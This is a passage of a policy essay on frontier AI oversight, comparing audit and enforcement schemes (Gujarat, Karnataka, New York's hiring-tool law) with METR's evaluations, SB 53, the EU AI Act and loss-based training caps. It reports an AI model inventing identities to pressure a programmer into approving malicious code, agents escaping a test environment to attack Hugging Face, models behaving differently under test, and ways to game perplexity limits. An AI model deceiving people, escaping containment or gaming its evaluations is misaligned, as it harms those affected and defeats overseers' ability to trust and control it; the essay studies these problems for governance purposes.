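Raji and colleagues cite the Gujarat experiment as evidence that auditors are more accurate when they are paid from a common pool. The experiment supports their general argument, but it changed four things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of paying auditors this way. Their other evidence is similar. For instance, car owners who can choose their inspector prefer lenient ones and tend to abandon emissions testing stations that fail their cars.

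They recommend that a regulator or an accrediting body choose the auditors, or that a central fund pay them. An oversight board would set standards and could punish auditors who broke them. Auditors would have to file their reports in a registry, where the public or approved applicants could read summaries and regulators could see more. The US Food and Drug Administration already does something like this with medical devices, reviewing the full application and then publishing a summary without the confidential parts. An arrangement like this would meet most of Anthropic's objection to publishing METR's evidence, because officials could check the work without giving the details to competitors.

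### Access in place of a fee

METR already satisfies the recommendation about payment, but access can influence an evaluator much as a fee can. An honest auditor in Gujarat risked losing the next year's contract, and METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges doubts that an accountant with such ties could legally audit a company. During the assessment at Anthropic, METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it.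 A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

The complaint about authority seems right, and the abandoned check on computing power illustrates it. But a flat no seems too strong. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. Six months later, METR found that the August report understated the acceleration. Gujarat's auditors, by contrast, mostly told their clients' regulator that everything was within the limit. METR's record suggests that it will criticise a company that gives it access, but does not show what it would have found at companies that refused.

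### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He said Anthropic would do this without waiting for others, and by October it had begun with METR. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported the idea of such access. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged in the White House accord to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators".

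Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. The comparison is helpful but makes the evaluators' position look stronger than it is, because a bank can't send its supervisors away or redact their conclusions. Embedding would probably solve the problem of short visits. To address another part of the problem, METR proposes periodic outside assessments throughout the industry, with clearer standards for what a company must disclose to the assessor and the public.

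### Scarcity, secrets and familiarity

The most practical objection to taking the choice away from developers is that there are few evaluators to choose from. Two and a half people is a small team for a company worth more than a trillion dollars, and the companies compete for the same specialists, as the job offer to METR's team member shows. Money can help, but training people takes longer. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation to government licences because licensing tends to reduce the supply of evaluators. They would also admit law firms, journalists and public interest groups, which could test a hiring tool, but few could interpret a frontier developer's internal training data.

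Trade secrets are a weaker objection to giving evaluators access. They are a better reason to limit what evaluators publish than what they see. Every audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed gives auditors some privileged access. The US standards institute NIST tests face recognition software through a controlled connection, without requiring companies to hand over their models. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels, and at the most restricted end its researchers refer to unreleased models only by codenames. Anthropic gave METR a great deal of internal data, so the company apparently considers the risk to its trade secrets manageable.

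Security deserves more weight, because each additional evaluator gives thieves another target. METR (2026) reported two incidents. In March attackers stole a key to publicly available models from METR and used up a large amount of credit. In May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group obtained anything sensitive, but calls both incidents near-misses. Evaluators could leave the data on the developer's computers, though the developer would then have more control over what they saw.

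The tests can also go wrong. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm.

Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which monitors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before. But an evaluator who keeps working with the same developer also learns how it works. METR's list of publications from October 2025 to November 2026 contains seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models and safety measures, not counting the assessment of Anthropic's research pace. For the first of them, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its draft both with and without redactions. A new evaluator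 would have needed time to learn what to ask for. American law on financial audits strikes a compromise by requiring the lead partner to rotate but letting the firm stay. The evidence on whether this improves audits is mixed.

### The four Gujarat changes in AI

The table sets the four changes in the Gujarat experiment beside current practice and proposals for AI.

| Change in Gujarat | AI evaluation now | Proposed for AI |
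|---|---|---|
| A lottery assigns the auditor | Developers invite or agree to evaluators | A regulator or accrediting body chooses |
| A central pool pays a fixed fee | Donors and taxpayers fund some evaluators | A central fund |
| A second team repeats a random 20% of readings | No routine equivalent | A board that monitors auditors |
| Accurate auditors earn more | No equivalent | Accreditation that an auditor can lose |

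A lottery to assign evaluators would be hard to run now. METR and SecureBio specialise in different dangers, so a draw for a particular evaluation might have only one suitable entrant. An outside body could still choose the evaluator, which would prevent a developer from rejecting a strict one. Trustees must approve Anthropic's outside reviewers, which partly serves this purpose, but Anthropic set up the trust itself.

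Central payment is the closest to being in place. Donations suit an organisation like METR, but donors can change their minds, and a large consulting firm won't work for free. Such firms also sell other services, and Raji and colleagues cite research in which financial auditors did worse work when their clients seemed likely to buy something else from them later. A levy on frontier developers could pay for evaluations without letting any company decide who gets its money.

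The most important missing safeguard is backchecks, which in Gujarat tested the auditors. METR compared Anthropic's public claims with the company's internal data, but that checked Anthropic rather than METR. Nobody outside the two organisations seems to be in a position to check METR's assessment.

For ordinary model tests, a second team could repeat a random sample on a saved copy of the same model, without telling the first team in advance which tests it would pick. If an evaluator runs 50 tests and misreports five, a second team that repeats ten at random has about a 69% chance of including at least one of the five. The second team could also repeat some tests through an ordinary customer account, in case the developer had prepared a special version for its evaluators. This would be the closest equivalent to an unannounced visit, but it wouldn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

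To check an assessment like the one at Anthropic, a second team would have to see the same internal data, recalculate the main estimates and read the redacted passages, because there is no simple test to repeat. The UK AI Security Institute might be able to do this, but it is one of METR's donors, which makes it a slightly awkward choice.

Backchecks would also have to come before any bonus for accuracy, because without them nobody would know which evaluators had been accurate. Even then, a judgement that a model is safe would be hard to score, since an unsafe model may avoid causing a disaster by luck. Narrower claims are easier to score. For example, later data could show whether METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace was about right. Raji and colleagues describe a penalty that works without a bonus. The Food and Drug Administration can withdraw an auditor's accreditation if a supplier the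 auditor certified later causes an outbreak of food poisoning.

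## Penalties in AI law: who looks for breaches and what follows

Evaluators can report that an AI company has broken a rule, but they can't fine it. Fines require an authority that looks for breaches and is willing to act on them. The laws for frontier developers are too new for us to know whether their authorities will do this. New York City has enforced an older and narrower law, on AI tools for hiring, since July 2023, and it found almost no breaches in the first two years.

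### A law that employers could decide did not apply

Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose among job applicants, for instance by sorting CVs or analysing video interviews. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants in the city about the tool.

The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool.

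Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it. A tool counts only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets the city's test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human decision. The law therefore applies to an employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and references 25%. It stops applying if the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, a change nobody outside the company can see.

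The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the American group Data & Society interviewed auditors and other experts about the law and could identify only around 20 employers that had published an audit (Groves, 2024, *Code & conduct*). New York has about 200,000 employers, but most are presumably too small to use such software, so these figures don't give a compliance rate. An employer that has published no audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be breaking the law. The researchers call this "null compliance", and the city can't tell which explanation is right without asking.

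Some employers paid for an audit but did not publish it. They had good reason, because a ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue, while the fine for not publishing was only $500 to $1,500 a day and the city might never impose it. The published audits therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Some of the numbers were also worthless. One auditor described a company that had no records of applicants' sex and assumed that it selected men and women at the same rate, which makes the ratio for women 1 whatever the tool does.

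Groves credits the law with giving auditors a standard test, and reports that the law led some companies to adopt more careful AI practices. But Groves concludes that the law failed in its main aim of making hiring fairer.

### The state checks the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller's staff interviewed city officials, read their procedures and made test complaints by phone. The staff also repeated a review of 32 companies that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had done.

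Three quarters of the test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was advised to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Among the 32 companies, the department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The Comptroller did not establish that all 17 were breaches. But the department had also picked an easy group to check, companies that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had already listed as having published audits. It therefore looked for mistakes by employers that had at least tried to comply and left out those that had published nothing.

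These figures give a rough estimate of an employer's risk. If a quarter of complaints reach the department and its reviewers notice one real problem in 17, about 1.5% of valid complaints lead to a finding. Even if every finding brought the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, the expected fine would be about $22 a day, assuming somebody complained. The two rates come from different tests, so the true figure could be quite different, but it would have to be many times higher to worry a large company.

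The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a way of finding breaches nobody had complained about, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Those steps could have produced the evidence of widespread non-compliance that the department said it had not seen.

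WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and that the mayor has given it more money and staff. It also has a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decision-making is one of its early priorities. Law firms that sell compliance advice have some reason to exaggerate the threat of enforcement, and there seems to be no publicly reported fine under Local Law 144 yet. Still, the department may now enforce the law much more strictly, even though its text has not changed.

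### Who can fine a frontier developer

The table shows who enforces the three main laws for frontier developers.

| Law | Who receives developers' reports | Who can fine or sue | Maximum fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | The Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines since August 2026 |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | The state Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
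| RAISE Act | A new office in New York's financial regulator | The state Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From January 2027 |

Illinois has also enacted a law of this kind, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU has the strongest formal powers. The AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself, and the Commission can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. In 2025 the office had more than 125 staff, though many work on other parts of the Act or on promoting AI in Europe.

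California's Attorney General can demand information by subpoena but has no comparable team for testing models. The Office of Emergency Services, which mostly prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and fires, has had to find people who understand AI, and it competes with AI companies for them. Since the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a report on how to implement SB 53, one of the report's authors has joined the office, another has gone to Anthropic, and one of its advisers has gone to OpenAI.

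*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as relying on the state to verify what companies disclose. It also recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. So the state has yet to build much of that verification.

No authority seems to have announced a fine under the EU's rules for general-purpose models or under SB 53 by early December 2026. The absence of EU fines is weak evidence about enforcement there, because the EU's power to fine was only four months old. New York's law had not yet taken effect.

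### Fixed fines and growing companies

SB 53's fines apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. For a company just above that line, a fine of $1 million is 0.2% of its yearly revenue. For a company with yearly revenue of $10 billion, it is 0.01%, or about 53 minutes' revenue. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $300 million, or 11 days' revenue.

The size of the EU fine can make up for a low chance of getting caught. At a 5% chance, the company with $10 billion in revenue would face an expected EU fine of $15 million, 15 times what it would pay for one violation of SB 53 even if California were certain to catch it. A developer that stood to earn $20 million by releasing a model a few days before its safety report was ready would still expect to profit in both cases.

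New York City's hiring law looks quite severe by comparison. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to about $547,000 a year, so an ordinary employer with one unaudited tool could in theory owe more than half of what a frontier developer could owe for breaking SB 53 once.

A developer could owe more if a court counted several violations, and an official finding that it had broken a safety law might drive away customers or investors. Embarrassment seems to have influenced the nurses in Karnataka, but a developer has little reason to fear either embarrassment or a fine unless somebody is likely to find the breach.

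### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, experimental AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, even though it looks like the kind of event that a frontier safety law should bring to the state's attention. SB 53 requires developers, for example, to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and nobody appears to have been hurt.

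The threshold was a political choice. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before he signed SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that the veto was a mistake. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 itself lost liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, turned to older laws instead. By the end of September he had opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He told Cheng (*Rob Bonta*, 2026) that his team was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic. On 16 November he sued OpenAI.

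The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or misleading business practices, and public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets the state stop conduct that endangers the community. It does not cite SB 53. Bonta wants the court to impose civil penalties and order OpenAI to stop the dangerous conduct. The Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation, but a court may find many violations if a company misled many customers, and 400 violations would reach the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

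Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. The complaint also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies. If the court accepts this, California will have punished a developer for ignoring its own safety promises without using the law written for that purpose.

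The complaint adds that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. In response to subpoenas, it allegedly sent public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Anthropic had also redacted much of METR's evidence, but an agreement allowed this. A company that withholds subpoenaed evidence takes a bigger risk, since a court can order it to comply.

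OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that the company takes the problem seriously and has worked constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). If other labs lose control of their agents as often, that might help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it would not answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about them.

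The complaint about being singled out raises a real problem, because the figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI itself. If a company that counts its failures gives the state evidence for a lawsuit, other developers may decide to keep worse records. California could reduce this problem by requiring every large developer to record and report such incidents, whether or not anyone was hurt.

The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations. The suit shows that an elected official was willing to act against one of the state's best-known companies within four months. But Hugging Face had told OpenAI about the attack and the press had covered it widely, while a missing risk assessment would attract much less attention.

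### Reasons to act, and reasons not to

Karnataka's officials had the attendance data but had reasons not to use it. The table shows whether each AI enforcer gets the data it needs, why it might not act, and who might complain if it didn't. The third column lists possible motives, not established ones.

| Enforcer | Does it get the data? | Why it might not act | Who might complain |
|---|---|---|---|
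| New York City's consumer department | Only published audits, and complaints that get through | Few staff, and a wish to seem friendly to business | Rejected applicants, who may not know that a tool scored them |
| The EU's AI Office | Yes, from developers that signed the Code of Practice | Fear of losing access to American models, or of a trade dispute | Companies that build on a model, and a panel of scientists |
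| California's Attorney General | Not routinely, as reports go to another office | Developers bring the state jobs and taxes | Victims, employees and voters |
| New York's Attorney General | From 2027, through the new office | The state also wants AI companies to invest there | Victims, employees and voters |

California has separated the incident data from the power to penalise, much as Karnataka did. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services pass incident reports to other state bodies but doesn't oblige it to. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so a journalist could not easily discover that the office had ignored one. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. The summary will show how many incidents developers reported, but not which companies reported none.

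The EU has done the most to give outsiders a formal role. A company that builds its product on someone else's model can file a complaint with the AI Office, and a panel of independent scientists can send the office an official warning. The scientists seem more promising, because a company that depends on a developer's model may not want to annoy the developer.

American attorneys general are usually elected, and voters can punish them for doing nothing about a famous case. This probably makes them more willing than a health officer in Karnataka to confront a powerful offender. It also gives them a reason to prefer dramatic cases to routine work, such as checking each year whether a dozen companies have followed their own safety frameworks.

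### Employees and private plaintiffs

An employee may know about a breach before any agency does. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities or their managers about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such warnings and tell each employee who uses it, every month, what they have done in response. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue the company and recover legal fees, without waiting for the Attorney General to act.

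The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem has to rely on more general whistleblower laws. The danger must also be specific and substantial. Someone at OpenAI who had seen agents escape without hurting anyone might reasonably have wondered whether that met the standard.

EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Employees can still have reasons to stay silent. Many own shares in their company, and a whistleblower who keeps the job may find it hard to get the next one. Even so, Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who publicly warned of a possible "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

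Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets members of the public sue a developer for breaking it, so they have to use older law, as Bonta did. Barmann notes that OpenAI also faces lawsuits over claims that ChatGPT led users into delusions and suicide. Damages in such cases depend on the harm and can far exceed $1 million, and the cases can proceed even if officials decline to act.

Private suits work less well where people don't know who or what harmed them. A New York applicant who suspects a biased hiring tool can use a published audit as evidence of discrimination, but Groves points out that the applicant has to bring and prove the case. Employers can make the case harder to bring and prove by not publishing the audit.

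Private suits also usually come after the damage, which is a problem for the most serious AI risks. If a developer skips a safety test and nothing goes wrong, no one has a loss to claim for. Hugging Face could point to an attack on its own systems, but in most of the 80 or more other incidents, perhaps nobody outside OpenAI had a reason to sue or even knew that anything had happened.

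## How far evidence from clinics and factories applies to AI developers

Nobody has run a randomised experiment on the oversight of frontier AI developers, and perhaps nobody ever will, because there are too few developers to divide into groups. Lessons from clinics and factories therefore apply by analogy. The older studies mostly found fault with organisations that had to run oversight even though it inconvenienced them, and frontier developers are in the same position.

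### The case for transfer

The studies give some reason to doubt that the failures came from something particular to India or to badly paid staff, so the findings may apply to AI companies too. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, in the same year. New York, one of the richest cities in the world, did little to enforce its law on hiring tools.

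Highly skilled engineers can undermine a test too. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that Volkswagen had written software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) that the company had adapted to the test instead of to the purpose of the regulation.

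These failures seem to require only that someone stands to lose from an accurate result and can soften the result or its consequences. Frontier developers are often in this position, so the same failures can happen at an AI company. But we can't infer from clinics and factories how often they will, especially since people tend to write about oversight that went wrong.

### A programme that worked until the government ran it

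Economists call the general problem *external validity*, or whether a result from one setting holds in another. A well-known test comes from Kenya, where earlier trials run by charities had found that extra teachers on short contracts raised pupils' test scores. The government then decided to hire 18,000 such teachers. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in 192 schools across the country that was part of this expansion. A lottery decided whether each school got a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, one through the government, or none.

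The contracts were identical, but test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools and not at all in the government's. Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. Bold and colleagues blame bureaucratic and political opposition, which delayed the government's programme and changed what people took the contracts to mean. The teachers' union fought the scheme, and the government agreed to give the contract teachers permanent jobs. A teacher who expects a permanent job has less reason to worry about renewing a short contract.

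The charity's programme worked in parts of Kenya far from the original trials, so the place seems to have mattered less than who ran the programme. That supports applying the older evidence to AI, because it suggests that the implementing organisation is the main thing to examine in any setting. But it is also a reason for caution about pilots. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the company's agreement, and a law that forced the same arrangement on every developer might achieve much less, even if its terms were the same.

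The failures seen in clinics and factories are probably a better guide to AI oversight than the remedies. One weak step between the monitoring record and the penalty can ruin a regime, and a single case is enough to show that a step can be weak. A remedy for one step works only if all the other steps work too. For example, Gujarat's new audit rules reduced pollution from the dirtiest plants partly because the regulator was already willing to cut off their electricity.

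### Counting nurses and measuring danger

Evaluators have to use tests to infer whether a model has a dangerous capability, whereas anyone who visits a clinic can see whether the nurse is there. A model that has the capability may still fail a test because the evaluator tested it poorly. Even honest evaluators with plenty of money and full access can therefore get the answer wrong.

An exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 shows how hard it is to find a suitable measure. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers usually report its logarithm, the *loss*. If a model gives probability pᵢ to each correct next token in a text of N tokens, then:

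**loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)**

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Developers measure this loss after *pretraining*, when a model has learned to predict text but has not yet gone through *reinforcement learning*, a later stage that rewards it for good answers.

OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, compared with about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), an article in The Rupture Brief. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but admits that he doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). He wants developers to stop at an agreed limit until they have reached a concrete milestone in monitoring what AI does.

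Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that developers show they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen if they didn't. So far the proposal includes a way to record developers' conduct but little else.

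Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, yet they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

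Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best models' capability overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it is, particularly if a cap pushed companies to put all their effort into the later stages.

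Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily worsen its score without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and so is very bad at predicting words that contain it. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70, and its developer raises the loss to 10 on one token in a hundred. The average becomes 0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 10, or about 0.79. By this measure, the model would appear less capable than OpenAI's models were when they started solving open problems.

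A Gujarat auditor who wanted a good reading had to make it up, and a second measurement could expose that. A developer who gamed perplexity through training would get a genuine reading, and anyone who repeated the test would confirm it. To detect the gaming, an inspector would have to look at how the developer trained the model. Larsen and colleagues still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is at least a concrete number, and they favour including it among other measures.

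The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic says it has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. A similar shift may have happened in Karnataka, where some staff seem to have made up for having to arrive on time by charging patients more.

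Anthropic also had a commercial reason to dislike the simplest version of the proposal. Its models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, and Davidmanheim explains that this lowers their perplexity per token and makes them look closer to any fixed limit. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so nobody can compare the published figures directly. These points don't make Kaplan's examples wrong, and most of the examples concern OpenAI's models. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan's post, unlike OpenAI's two essays, mentions outside checks.

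### Measures that become targets

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that people who know how they are assessed start working towards the measure instead of its purpose. Gasser and colleagues apply this to AI tests, some of which have already lost part of their value. For example, OpenAI disclosed that several standard test sets had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, so a higher score could mean either that the model was better or that it had seen the questions.

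They argue that the problem is worse in AI because nothing stands between the test and the model's adaptation to it. That seems too strong, because a developer chooses what to train a model on and can keep a test out of training. The accident with GPT-4 shows that this takes care, but carelessness by a company is a familiar problem that an inspector can look for.

The teachers' cameras still improved attendance after four years, which is a partial counterexample to the claim that every measure decays under enough pressure. A teacher who spends five hours at school with eight children is already doing much of what the charity wanted, so working towards the measure did little harm. A model's loss on a company's private code is a much less direct measure of safety than attendance is of teaching. Measures of AI are therefore likely to decay faster on average, and those closest to actual harm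 are likely to last longest.

Unlike a factory chimney, an AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Even an accurate record of how it behaves in tests may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves in use.

### A handful of companies

Gujarat's regulator had to monitor thousands of plants. An authority for frontier AI would oversee perhaps a dozen companies, only a few of which are developing the most advanced models. It could afford to station several inspectors permanently at each company, which no health department could do for its clinics.

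Random selection of developers is less useful when there are so few. If an authority picks one of five developers at random to visit each quarter, each has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of going the whole year without a visit. The authority would do better to visit all five. Within each company, it could still choose at random which test to repeat or which incident records to read. A large developer produces thousands of these, so the reasoning behind the Gujarat backchecks still applies.

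An industry with few companies can also capture its overseers more easily. Officials who deal with the same companies for years get to know their staff, may hope to work there, and need their cooperation for the next visit. Each company is also harder to replace than a textile factory, since a regulator that closes one factory out of hundreds loses very little. Karnataka was lenient with doctors because they were scarce, and a government that relies on two or three AI developers for its own software and defence might be lenient with them for much the same reason.

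On the other hand, neglect is easier to notice when there are few companies. If the authority skips one of five, a journalist can find out by asking about each one. This may offset some of the risk of capture, but only if the authority has to publish what it did.

### Harm that comes all at once

An absent nurse does a little damage every day, while a single failure by an advanced AI system could do a great deal in a short time, so the standard for a good result is different. Suppose developers would release ten unsafe models a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. A regime that stops eight of them cuts the yearly risk from 9.6% to 2.0%. An 80% reduction in absence would be a great success in a clinic, but the two unsafe models still released each year would add up to an 18% chance of catastrophe over a decade.

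It would also be hard to tell whether the regime was working. Researchers in Karnataka could detect a change of a few percentage points because absence was common and they could count it. If every AI release carried a 2% chance of disaster, there would still be about a 55% chance of getting through 30 releases without one (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). Officials could easily take that as proof that their checks were adequate, or unnecessary. Near misses, such as agents that escape without hurting anyone, are more common than disasters, so officials would have to count those instead.

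High stakes might make people enforce rules more willingly. An AI company's staff would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, whereas a health officer in Udaipur lost nothing when a village clinic stayed shut. After an agent escaped from its test environment, OpenAI by its own account temporarily stopped both training and testing its strongest models in September, even though the pause weakened its competitive position. This is some evidence that fear of an accident can outweigh the wish to keep going. But the pause came after an incident, and a company that takes a risk keeps most of the profit while the public bears most of the danger.

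### Rules that go out of date before they decay

Officials in Udaipur stopped enforcing a sensible rule, but an AI rule may stop covering what matters even while everyone obeys it. Caputo (2025) gave an early warning of this in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Most governments were writing laws on the assumption that more capable models would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods.

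Caputo also cited growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits, but it was not, and OpenAI's pretraining loss has since fallen remarkably fast. The warning about the laws has still held up, for a different reason. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less computing power than the RAISE Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, often much less (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Some of these models were the most capable of their time. A developer may still have duties under the law because of one larger model, but the threshold has stopped identifying the most capable models without anyone having to cheat or ask for an exemption.

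In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR staff member who prefers perplexity to computing power as a measure because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

Tests go out of date as well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that from April 2024 the best score on its index of capabilities rose about 90% faster than before. According to an article on the Chinese site 53AI, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 on a test of reproducing the results of published papers, and fifteen months later they were close to the maximum score. Gujarat took longer than those fifteen months to put its new audit scheme into effect after approving it.

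Decay matters in AI too, because officials may lose interest in a regime before it becomes obsolete. The nurses' clocks lost their effect in about six months, well within the useful life of that test. A rule that needs frequent revision also gives a developer more occasions to weaken it.

### Which lessons carry over

The table sorts the main lessons by how well they apply to AI developers despite these differences. The ratings are judgements, since no experiment has tested any of the lessons on a frontier developer.

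| Lesson from the older schemes | Carries over | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People who bear the cost of refusing exemptions tend to grant them | Strongly | It depends on incentives, which developers share |
| Better records change little if nobody acts on them | Strongly | A penalty for an AI company has to get through the same steps |
| Auditors who depend on the audited party go easy on it | Strongly for fees, less so for access | Evaluators who depend on access have still published criticism |
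| Random backchecks keep reports honest | Weakly | They suit tests that someone can repeat, but not judgements about danger |
| Automatic penalties keep people working | Weakly | No measure of danger is as hard to fake as a teacher's photographs |
| A large average improvement means success | Not at all | One remaining failure could outweigh all the others |
| The size and duration of the effects | Not at all | They depended on local wages, rules and officials |

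Gujarat's new rules removed 80% of false readings, but that is not a reason to expect embedded evaluators to remove the same share of false safety claims.

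## Designing AI oversight for the time when its sponsors lose interest

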